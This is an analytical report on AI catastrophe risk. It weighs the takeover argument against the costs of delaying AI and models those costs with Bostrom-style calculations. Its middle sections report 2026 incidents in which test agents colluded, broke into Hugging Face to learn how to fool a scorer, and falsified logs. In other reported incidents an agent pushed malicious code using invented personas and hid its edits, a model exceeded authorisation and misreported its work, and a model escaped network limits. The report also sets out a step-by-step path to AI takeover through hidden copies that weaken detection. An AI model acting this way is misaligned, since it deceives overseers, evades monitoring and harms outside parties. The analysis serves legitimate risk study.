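Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare training to evolution in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection gave people a taste for sweetness because it favoured those who sought out energy-rich food. Many people now satisfy that taste with sweeteners such as sucralose, which contain almost no energy. Nobody who knew only the evolutionary pressure would have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's goals to depart from its training just as strangely once it has options it never had in training.

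Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, denies this premise for superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at every kind of intellectual work. Swoboda and colleagues quote her as saying that she doesn't believe such a system "wouldn't care about our values". The usual reply is that knowing what people value is different from acting on it. A con man, for example, knows that his victims want to keep their savings and takes them anyway. Mitchell may still be right that a model trained on human writing picks up human scruples along with human knowledge, and the incidents of 2026 give some evidence of how firm those scruples are.

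An essay in the Breakthrough Journal calls the concept of misalignment "incoherent", because people apply the word both when a model follows instructions, for example to make a bioweapon, and when it doesn't. Under the definitions used here, the bioweapon case is misuse, so that part of the objection no longer applies. The essay also objects that humans have no single will for a machine to align with, and that armies are building AI weapons to do exactly what most people would want an AI never to do. That objection is harder to answer, but a system can also depart from what everyone who built or used it intended, and the takeover argument depends only on that possibility.

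Philosophers call the third premise instrumental convergence, and it doesn't assume that the system hates people. Whatever a system is trying to do, it can't do it after being switched off, and it can usually do it better with more money, computing power or access. Swoboda and colleagues add two more intermediate aims: improving one's own abilities and keeping one's goals from being changed.

The word "most" is the weak part of the premise, because developers don't pick goals at random from all possible goals. The premise is convincing for goals that are open-ended or extremely hard to achieve, but much less so for a modest task that a system can complete. A system whose only goal is to finish a spreadsheet by noon has little to gain from taking over.

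Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, dispute the fourth premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a system may be very good at planning and still control nothing, because people decide what to connect it to and tend to trust a machine with important decisions only after it has worked reliably on less important ones. Owners can also restrict what a system can access, monitor it and keep the means to stop it. Defenders of the premise reply that a system good at hacking and persuasion could gain access that nobody had given it.

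They often add an idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to improve its own intelligence could use each improvement to make further ones. It might leave its overseers far behind before they understood what was happening. This would make the fourth premise much more plausible, but isn't necessary for it. If the same progress took ten years, the overseers would have more time to react but could still lose.

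The fifth premise attracts the least criticism. Software doesn't grow old and die as dictators do, and a system with access to enough computers could keep copies of itself on many of them. But people could probably reverse a smaller loss of control, such as losing control of one company's computers for a month.

### Sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a sudden takeover, in which a superintelligence would behave well while people could stop it and would act against them only when it expected to win. They think everyone would then die because the system would use the planet's matter and energy for its own purposes and make no provision for keeping humans alive. They admit that they can't say how it would win, but they think the outcome is easier to predict, because a much more intelligent system would find a method that its opponents had not thought of.

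Critics find this too convenient, because nobody can check whether a method would work if nobody can describe it. A 2025 RAND study tried to rule out ways in which AI might cause human extinction. According to an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, RAND dismissed nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that an AI could secretly manufacture extremely potent greenhouse gases. The essay's objection is that an AI that could secretly take over so much industry could presumably make more warheads too. That is a fair criticism of the study, but it gives little reason to think the danger is smaller.

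Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and culture have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people to function. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them fairly content, whereas one funded by oil can ignore them more easily. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and writes most of what people read, institutions lose that reason to serve human interests, and citizens may still vote but have very little influence. No single step has to look alarming. A firm replaces its managers with AI because its competitors have done so, and a ministry lets a system draft its policies because the drafts are good.

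This resembles the coup argument, but without a plotter. It doesn't require a scheming system or one AI far ahead of everyone else. It could happen even if each AI did what its owner asked, because the owners would be competing and each would lose by holding back.

Gradual disempowerment is easier to believe than a sudden takeover, but also easier to interrupt. People have taken back powers from markets, churches and kings, and they would have years to notice their influence shrinking. Kulveit and colleagues answer that people had the leverage to take powers back because they were needed. The process could hardly finish by the end of 2029, although choices made before then could start it, and it might kill nobody directly. For both reasons, it would count for very little in a ranking of risks by deaths this decade.

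### The break-in at Hugging Face

Until recently, most evidence for the takeover argument came from thought experiments and small laboratory demonstrations. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and started working together. About 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

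These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They then gained full administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. A security alert exposed them on 19 July, eight days after they first ran commands at Hugging Face.

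Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents already had a trick for producing the correct flag for any task, but their written reasoning as they worked shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Most people had first assumed that the agents were after the answers. Fortune (2026) reported it that way in July, and quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI, which puts more weight on the search for solutions online, says that its scorer never made the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the effort did not improve their scores.

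A badly designed test can explain some of this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the agents' message board were among those 198. The agents had an enormous budget for reasoning and rarely gave up. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that it applies to its products, and the system the agents used to communicate was connected to the internet. An OpenAI team had noticed forbidden messages and internet use in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how much this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several missed warnings. Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched ever used the message board.

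Yet the design of the test explains the agents' opportunity and frustration better than it explains their behaviour. An impossible exam may explain why a student cheats, but not why he breaks into somebody else's house. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. One agent wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" but kept considering it. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. The episode also counts against Mitchell's hope, at least for present systems, since the models could state the relevant rule and still break it.

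The best evidence for the second premise, that training can produce goals nobody intended, is OpenAI's study of its own training. Elaborate cheating and forbidden communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the breach, and training then reinforced the cheating. The Breakthrough Journal essay gives a similar account, in which training rewarded tactics that the agents then used in a poorly secured environment. It cites this as a reason to doubt that the agents acted of their own volition, but the premise doesn't depend on volition, and the essay describes how training produced goals nobody intended. OpenAI itself concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

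The evidence for the third premise is mixed. As the premise predicts, the agents collected passwords and access that might be useful later, and some stopped working on their own tasks to gather resources for the group. But several agreed to experiments that ended their own runs because the group might learn something. This is consistent with the theory, in which survival matters only as a means to a goal, but it doesn't fit the familiar picture of an AI that resists being shut down.

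The agents were also not trying hard to deceive people. They found a way to run one command while the record showed another, and at least 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined contained such false entries. The entries that the investigators saw were obvious small tests aimed at the automatic scorer. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The investigators looked mostly at the week from 7 to 13 July, so the account of the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network relies on what OpenAI has said.

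### The British tests

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar surprise less than two weeks later. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge inside a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs between them.

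Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and it invented people who pressed the maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents never broke out of the isolated computers they ran on. Nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone, because AISI didn't think models trained to behave well needed to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it appear that the challenge had no permitted solution. AISI can't say whether the agent thought the maintainer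 was a real person or part of a fictional exercise, which makes a considerable difference to how bad its conduct was.

But in other runs, agents acted this way even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. This makes the British runs, in one respect, better evidence of misaligned goals than the break-in at Hugging Face, where most of the agents faced tasks that no model had solved. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). The name fits because the agent does what it was asked to do, but by means that the person asking would have forbidden if they had thought of them.

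Nine runs out of 43 is about one in five, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. The runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour would be elsewhere.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI found similar tendencies in GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. It shelved the release after internal tests, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done. OpenAI described it as more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

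This finding is less dramatic, but it is harder to blame on a faulty test because the problem showed up when OpenAI was checking whether the model was fit for customers. The new model was better than the old one at finishing difficult jobs, and according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles and also stay within its limits. That trade-off is an everyday example of the second premise, because OpenAI wanted persistence and got a model that also overstepped its limits. The press reports give no figure for how often this happened, and a model that falsely reports completed work may be mistaken rather than lying.

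The shelving also supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a company tested a system, disliked the result and declined to give it more freedom. Detection seems to have improved. On 20 September, another OpenAI model got around its network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. In July, the company had taken more than a week to notice. But tests protect people only if a model behaves the same way afterwards, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

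### Could it happen before 2030?

All of these incidents are strong evidence that training sometimes produces unintended goals, but they provide much less evidence about whether a system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it. In every case, people easily stopped the system once they noticed the problem. OpenAI quarantined the model that had driven the July attack, and AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert.

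Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, has tried to trace a path from that incident to a takeover. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she writes that, compared with the reward hacking known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". On her path, agents first set up a hidden group of copies that keeps running inside an AI company. They bring newer and more capable models into the group and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Meanwhile, the company hands more of its work to AI, until the hidden group controls the development of future models. If governments and armies depend on those models by then, the group could take power by force.

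Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months. She doesn't predict a takeover in that time, though readers have taken her to mean that. Her "more than 50%" is a judgement of how far things have come, not a probability, and the rest of the way may be much harder. The agents in July had no plan beyond fooling a scorer. The later steps on her path need newer models to side with the group, a company to miss the problem for a long time, and armed forces to hand over a great deal to AI. All of this would have to happen in about three years for a takeover to occur this decade.

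Her path involves models that a company uses internally before, or instead of, releasing them. The July agents ran mostly on a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The Breakthrough Journal may be right that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards, but that claim doesn't cover models used internally.

#### Coxon and Hubinger

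Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was right that developers believe this, and put his own estimate of the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* gave his estimate as under 10%, but the post, as quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, says over 10%.

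The two men were talking about different periods. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean a little over 3% by the end of 2029. The figure would be lower if the danger grows as systems improve, and Hubinger says that current models are not an extinction threat. Coxon agrees, and told CNN that "right now there's no risk of extinction" because the systems aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it, and he told the Wall Street Journal that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027.

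Coxon's claim reports what his colleagues believe, and "could" gives no probability. He had also been at Anthropic for only four months. But he left before his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so the suspicion that companies profit from the alarm doesn't obviously apply to him. He also told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, which someone trying to damage the company wouldn't say.

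Insiders see unreleased models and the results of unpublished tests, so their worry deserves some weight. But Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody has a method for deriving such a number from the incidents. The people who join these companies are also an unusual group. According to Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company and knew the early movement around AI risk at Oxford, many of them expected catastrophe before there was any system to be afraid of. He told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that too many people in the field "interpret all events in light of this story". That explains why they would worry even without the incidents, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about what the July agents did.

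#### The sceptics' replies

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away". He said that if he had to worry about either an AI or a virus escaping from a laboratory and killing millions of people, he would worry about the virus. That comparison is hard to fault for today's AI and today's viruses, and Coxon and Hubinger would presumably accept it. They disagree with him about how quickly AI will change. Etzioni gave no date, so "very far away" could mean five years or fifty.

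The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long doubted that systems of the present kind will lead to human-level intelligence. In 2023 he said that he was "not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now", because the scenarios were "not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). Since then, only the early stages of the scenarios have become more concrete. After July 2026 it is easy to picture agents hiding inside a company's network, but how they would get from there to killing eight billion people by 2030 is about as vague as it was in 2023.

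The Breakthrough Journal essay argues that the danger comes from what AI can do, not from any will of its own, since software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. On this view, the greater risk is what people will do with the software, and attention to machines with minds of their own has distracted from it. Defenders of the takeover argument can accept most of this. Cotra's path to takeover requires capable systems that persistently pursue the wrong goal, whether or not they are conscious. The two sides still disagree about whether ordinary security measures will keep working against systems that are better at hacking than the people guarding them.

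Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, because organisations have to rebuild themselves around a new technology before it can do much, and because regulation and caution slow adoption further in dangerous fields. Their account fits hospitals and ministries well, but it fits AI companies less well because they adopt their own models almost immediately, and Cotra's path to takeover begins inside one of these companies. Still, their account suggests that the last step of that path, in which armies depend on AI so heavily that whoever controls the AI controls the armies, will take longer than the first.

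#### What the defenders answer

Defenders of the argument point out that confident predictions of slow progress have a poor record. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on difficult competition maths problems. Their median forecast was that the best model would score about 13% by the following summer, but it scored about 50%. The incidents of 2026 also surprised people who study AI for a living. Cotra lists five things she got wrong about the July attack before she saw the evidence, and AISI admits that it didn't revisit its policy on internet access quickly enough as models improved.

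Optimists about AI have been wrong too. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Such failed forecasts support wide uncertainty about dates, which counts equally against claims that a takeover before 2030 is impossible and claims that it is likely.

The other answer is that people may get only one attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares compare controlling AI to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach once something fails in flight. People made aircraft safe by investigating crashes, but they couldn't do the same after a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor expect plenty of smaller failures to learn from first, and in 2026 that is what happened. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and began to isolate its test systems more strictly.

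How reassuring this is depends on whether the next failure will be as easy to see, and Cotra fears it won't be. She thinks the July agents could easily have hidden their tracks if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automatic scorer. If she is right, a year without incidents could mean either that the new safeguards were working or that agents had become better at concealment, and outside observers couldn't tell which.

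## The case for putting failure to use AI first

About 62 million people die each year, mostly from disease and old age. People who rank failure to use AI first believe that AI could prevent a large share of these deaths, and that caution about AI may lead to more deaths than it prevents. These deaths are certain, unlike a coup or an AI takeover, but it is uncertain how many of them AI would prevent.

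Failure to use AI gets little attention because it leaves no visible victims. If a regulator approves a drug that harms people, doctors can identify the patients and newspapers can interview their families. If the regulator approves a good drug two years late, some patients die who would have lived, but nobody can tell which ones. An official who fears blame therefore has more reason to avoid the first mistake than the second, even if the second kills more people. The lack of visible victims also makes the harm easy to exaggerate, because anyone can imagine an AI that would have cured everybody and attribute every death to not having it.

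Even if AI could prevent all of the 62 million deaths that occur each year, failing to use it for five years would allow 310 million deaths, too few to count as a global catastrophe. Failing to use AI could still cause the decade's largest avoidable loss of life, and it could help turn an epidemic into a catastrophe if officials ignored a tool that would have contained the disease.

### How the idea developed

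Floridi, Cowls and colleagues wrote in *AI4People* (2018) that a society can use AI well, underuse it, overuse it or misuse it. They expected underuse to come mostly from good intentions. Fear or ignorance might lead to clumsy regulation, too little investment, or a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. They also warned that people may underuse AI for fear of misuse, so treating misuse as the greatest risk could make failure to use AI more likely.

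The United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert advisory body, introduced the term "missed uses" for failing to take up and share AI's benefits. The body blamed lack of trust, lack of capacity and ineffective governance. Floridi and colleagues had worried about bad regulation, while the advisers also worried about a lack of regulation. Either could keep a hospital from buying software for reading scans, since the hospital won't buy it without an independent check that it works, and bad regulation could make that check take five years.

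The American investor Marc Andreessen was much more aggressive in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes his belief that AI can save lives "if we let it". Fortune (2023) quotes his claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". Murder is the wrong word, since a government that delays a system because it might kill people is trying to prevent deaths. Andreessen is right that failing to act can kill people, but this is also true of failing to stop a dangerous system. Fortune objected that he had left out the lives AI might end.

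Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the fullest account of what people could lose by failing to use AI. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that such systems could achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten years. By then, medicine might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancers and double the human lifespan to about 150.

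Amodei's main reason is that progress in biology depends on a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, which cleverer researchers could make sooner. Scientists knew in the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took about 25 more years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei's company sells AI, and he says much of this is guesswork.

Yet Amodei doesn't rank missed use first. He says he usually talks about risks because market forces will bring many of the benefits anyway, whereas what people do can greatly change the risks. This argument about where effort makes the most difference is a problem for anyone who wants governments to put missed use first. It applies better to a profitable cancer drug than to flood warnings for farmers who can't pay, which markets are less likely to provide.

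### Why useful tools go unused

Some failures to use AI are deliberate, as when a company or government holds back a system because it fears what the system might do. OpenAI and Anthropic did this with some of their own work in 2026. The harm from such a delay depends on what the system would have done in the meantime, which nobody can observe.

Rules can have the same effect without anyone intending it. A privacy law may keep researchers from combining hospital records, and an approval process designed for drugs may not suit software that changes every month. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but were held back by regulation or misplaced fears. Some rules also prevent harm, so the delay they cause isn't all waste.

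In poor countries, the obstacle is more often access. A clinic without reliable electricity, digital records or anyone to maintain the equipment can't use a diagnostic system, even if it is legal and free. The United Nations advisers warned that a handful of states, companies and individuals could get most of the benefits. They found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven international AI governance initiatives they examined. They proposed a network to build skills and a global fund for AI, neither of which depends much on how fast companies train their next models.

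Finally, an institution can have the tool, the money and permission to use it, and still not use it. An electricity company may keep its old forecasting method because its engineers trust it and nobody gets promoted for replacing it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that organisations adapt slowly also applies here.

Training the next model faster would reduce only the missed use caused by deliberate delay. If poverty and habit cause most of it, the remedy is money for clinics, staff training and maintenance, which people who want to pause frontier AI could also support.

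### Disease

AI's best-known achievement in biology is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins and earned its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. A protein's shape can help researchers find where a drug might attach, but it doesn't show whether the drug will make a sick person better.

Other uses of AI are closer to helping patients. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI found 29% more cancers than the standard method and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Earlier detection should save some of these women, but confirming that fewer die takes years. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule for a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. In a 71-patient trial reported in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained some lung capacity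 over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost some, but the trial was too small to show whether the drug prolongs life. The AI-written viruses that kill bacteria might treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but they are still at the laboratory stage.

There are useful tools and promising candidates, but nothing so far that would noticeably reduce 62 million deaths. The slow steps come after the discovery. Cells take time to grow, animal experiments can take months, and trials in people often take years. Amodei accepts this and compares research to an air force, which gains little from more pilots if it has run out of planes.

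Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. An average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need a very large trial to detect the benefit and weigh it against the side effects. If a drug cured most patients, they could show that it worked quickly. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. If he is right, earlier approval would have saved many of the people who died of COVID-19 in the other seven months.

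This is a good argument about trials, but approved vaccines still have to reach people. At the end of 2021, a year after the first vaccinations, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the mid-twentieth century, but it still kills more than a million people a year. Amodei's claim that people generally get new medicines once they exist is much truer of rich countries than of poor ones. Even if an AI system designed a better tuberculosis drug by next spring, patients would still need a diagnosis, a steady supply of pills and a nurse within walking distance.

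Existing tools and medicines could also prevent most of the deaths that AI could prevent through 2029. The enormous benefits Amodei describes would come mostly in the 2030s, and only if AI as capable as he imagines arrives soon.

### Climate

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate that AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year by 2035. Their estimate covers three sectors that produce about half of the world's emissions.

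| Sector | What AI would improve | Yearly saving by 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Forecasting and grid management, so that solar and wind farms supply more usable electricity | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | The taste, texture and price of substitutes | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | Vehicle sharing, cheaper batteries and better-placed charging points | 0.5 to 0.6 |

The three sectors emitted 27.2 billion tonnes in 2023, so AI would save the equivalent of 12 to 20% of that. The researchers projected how widely people would adopt each low-carbon product if governments kept their announced climate pledges. They then judged how much AI would improve the product's price, appeal and availability, and used the adoption history of similar technologies to estimate the resulting sales.

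More than half of the highest figure comes from food. To reach it, substitutes would have to take 27 to 50% of the meat and dairy market by 2035, compared with 8 to 14% without AI. That would be a very large change in diet in about nine years, and it depends at least as much on what people like to eat as on what AI can do. The 1.8 billion tonnes from power are more believable, because grid operators can save them without anyone changing their diet.

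Stern and colleagues left out rebound effects. If AI makes driving or manufacturing cheaper, people may do more of it, and oil companies can use AI too. They also left out other sectors, where AI might cut emissions further. An earlier study by Microsoft with PwC projected savings of 1.5 to 4% of global emissions by 2030, and one by Google with BCG projected 5 to 10%. Microsoft and Google both sell AI, and neither study was peer reviewed. Stern and colleagues' paper was peer reviewed, but several of them work for the consultancy Systemiq and they haven't released the underlying data openly. LSE, one of the institutions involved, wrote in its press release *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually* that the reductions depend on people applying AI "effectively" in the areas that matter.

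AI also uses a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects that they will use about 945 in 2030. Generating the 2030 amount would emit about 0.43 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at 0.45 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, roughly the recent world average. AI would account for only part of this, since data centres also do other work. Stern and colleagues estimate that data centres and AI will add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions by 2035. The top of that range is half of their lowest estimate of the savings.

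AI's emissions are more certain than the cuts it could make possible. Companies are already building the data centres, while the cuts depend on utilities, farmers and drivers who may never change what they do. If they don't, the world would have AI's emissions without most of the cuts. But warming depends on emissions that accumulate over decades, so very few of the deaths from such a failure would come before 2030.

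### Disaster warning

Traditional weather forecasting uses a supercomputer to solve equations for how air moves. An AI model instead learns patterns from decades of past weather. Training the model takes a lot of computing, but once trained it can produce a forecast in minutes on a single machine. This matters most to poor countries, which can't afford a supercomputer. Stern and colleagues report that Google's Flood Hub predicts floods up to five days ahead and covers more than 80 countries. Floods threaten about 1.5 billion people and do around $50 billion of damage a year.

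A forecast saves lives only if somebody passes it on and people can act on it. In 2008, Indian forecasters warned Myanmar about Cyclone Nargis about two days before it struck. The military government did little to alert or move people, and about 138,000 died or went missing. A better forecasting model would have done little for the victims, who needed warnings and solid shelter. Bangladesh, which lost at least 300,000 people to a cyclone in 1970, has since built shelters and trained tens of thousands of volunteers to carry warnings from village to village. Later cyclones there have killed far fewer people.

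Disaster warning is probably the clearest case of failure to use AI, because the tools exist, cost little and frighten nobody. But the harm is small compared with the other risks in this report. Natural disasters kill roughly 40,000 to 50,000 people in an average year, less than 0.1% of all deaths, and many of those deaths are from earthquakes, which nobody can forecast.

### What a year's delay would cost

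Suppose that advanced AI would halve the number of deaths. A year's delay would then cost 31 million lives, or about 0.4% of the 8.2 billion people alive. If the delay also makes human extinction less likely, it saves some lives on average. For people now alive, the delay is worthwhile only if

*reduction in the chance of extinction × 8.2 billion > 31 million*,

which means a reduction of more than about 0.4 percentage points. If the chance of extinction from AI is 10%, the year would have to remove about a twenty-fifth of it. If the chance is 0.1%, no delay could save enough people to justify itself.

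The answer changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Lives lost per year of delay | Reduction in extinction risk that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents half of all deaths | 31 million | 0.38 points |
| AI prevents a tenth | 6.2 million | 0.076 points |
| AI prevents a hundredth | 620,000 | 0.0076 points |
| AI prevents half, and extinction counts as losing 20 billion lives | 31 million | 0.16 points |
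| AI prevents half, and extinction counts as losing 10 quadrillion lives | 31 million | 0.0000003 points |

On the last line, almost any delay that makes extinction even slightly less likely is worth having. The figures that count only people alive today are closer to what people argue about, but even those treat every death as an equal loss, although most people who die in a given year are old. If each person saved gained 15 more years, a year's delay would lose 465 million years of life, while extinction would lose about 328 billion (8.2 billion people with an average of 40 years left). The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify the delay would then fall from 0.38 percentage points to 0.14. But if AI also stopped people from ageing, the people saved could gain centuries, and this correction would no longer apply.

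*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) makes a similar calculation for science in general. Life expectancy had been rising by 0.338 years a year for decades before 2019, and the paper attributes about 56% of this to science. Each year of research therefore gave a newborn about ten more weeks of life, or 0.26% of a 73-year lifespan. If we ignore higher incomes, which the paper also counts, delaying all science by a year would benefit that child only if it reduced the child's risk of death by more than about 0.26 percentage points. This threshold is close to those for AI, and it is based on a measured trend instead of a guess about future machines.

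All of this assumes that delay reduces the danger. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, notes that waiting gives researchers more time to make AI safe but also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, that a safe superintelligence could reduce. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if AI accounts for a large share of it, and to raise the total if AI's share is small. People's views on delay will therefore depend on how likely they already think takeover is.

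### Bostrom in 2003 and in 2026

Nick Bostrom has argued both sides of this question. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live if humanity spread through space. He argued that each year of delay would waste a vast number of possible lives, but that reaching the stars at all matters far more than reaching them early, because they will last for billions of years. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

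Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive now and mostly recommends moving quickly. He replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" as well, a line Clark (2026) also quotes in *Import AI 445*. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left without it. He supposes that with it, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit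 would be 33%.

The 97% figure is so high because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. Few parents would accept a 97% chance that their children die next week in return for a 3% chance that the family lives for centuries. People also care about more than their own life expectancy, including their children's lives and the survival of humanity. Bostrom admits that most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. When he adjusts for this, the best launch date moves later.

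He also considers the case where safety research lowers the risk over time. The best delay is then usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. Launching early makes sense if safety research progresses very fast, because the risk soon falls, and usually also if it progresses very slowly, because waiting reduces the risk only a little.

But these models overstate how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year before launch, to match an average of 40 years of remaining life. But only about one person in 132 actually dies each year, because most people are young or middle-aged and their risk comes later. A delay of a year or two would therefore kill only about a third as many people as the models imply.

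Bostrom advises developing the technology quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before putting it into general use. He expects researchers to make the system safer much faster during the pause because they could study the real thing instead of guessing about it. The advice assumes that the system can do no great harm while they study it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, and Cotra's path to a takeover begins with a company's unreleased models.

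In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he left out future generations because the paper was already long, and that the best timing overall also depends on other factors. So he hasn't withdrawn his 2003 argument. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he should be more impatient than most, since older people have less time to wait for a cure.

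*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also concludes that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher one. An ageing billionaire or head of state might therefore sincerely want to launch a system that would be far too risky for a healthy teenager.

### Narrow tools and general ones

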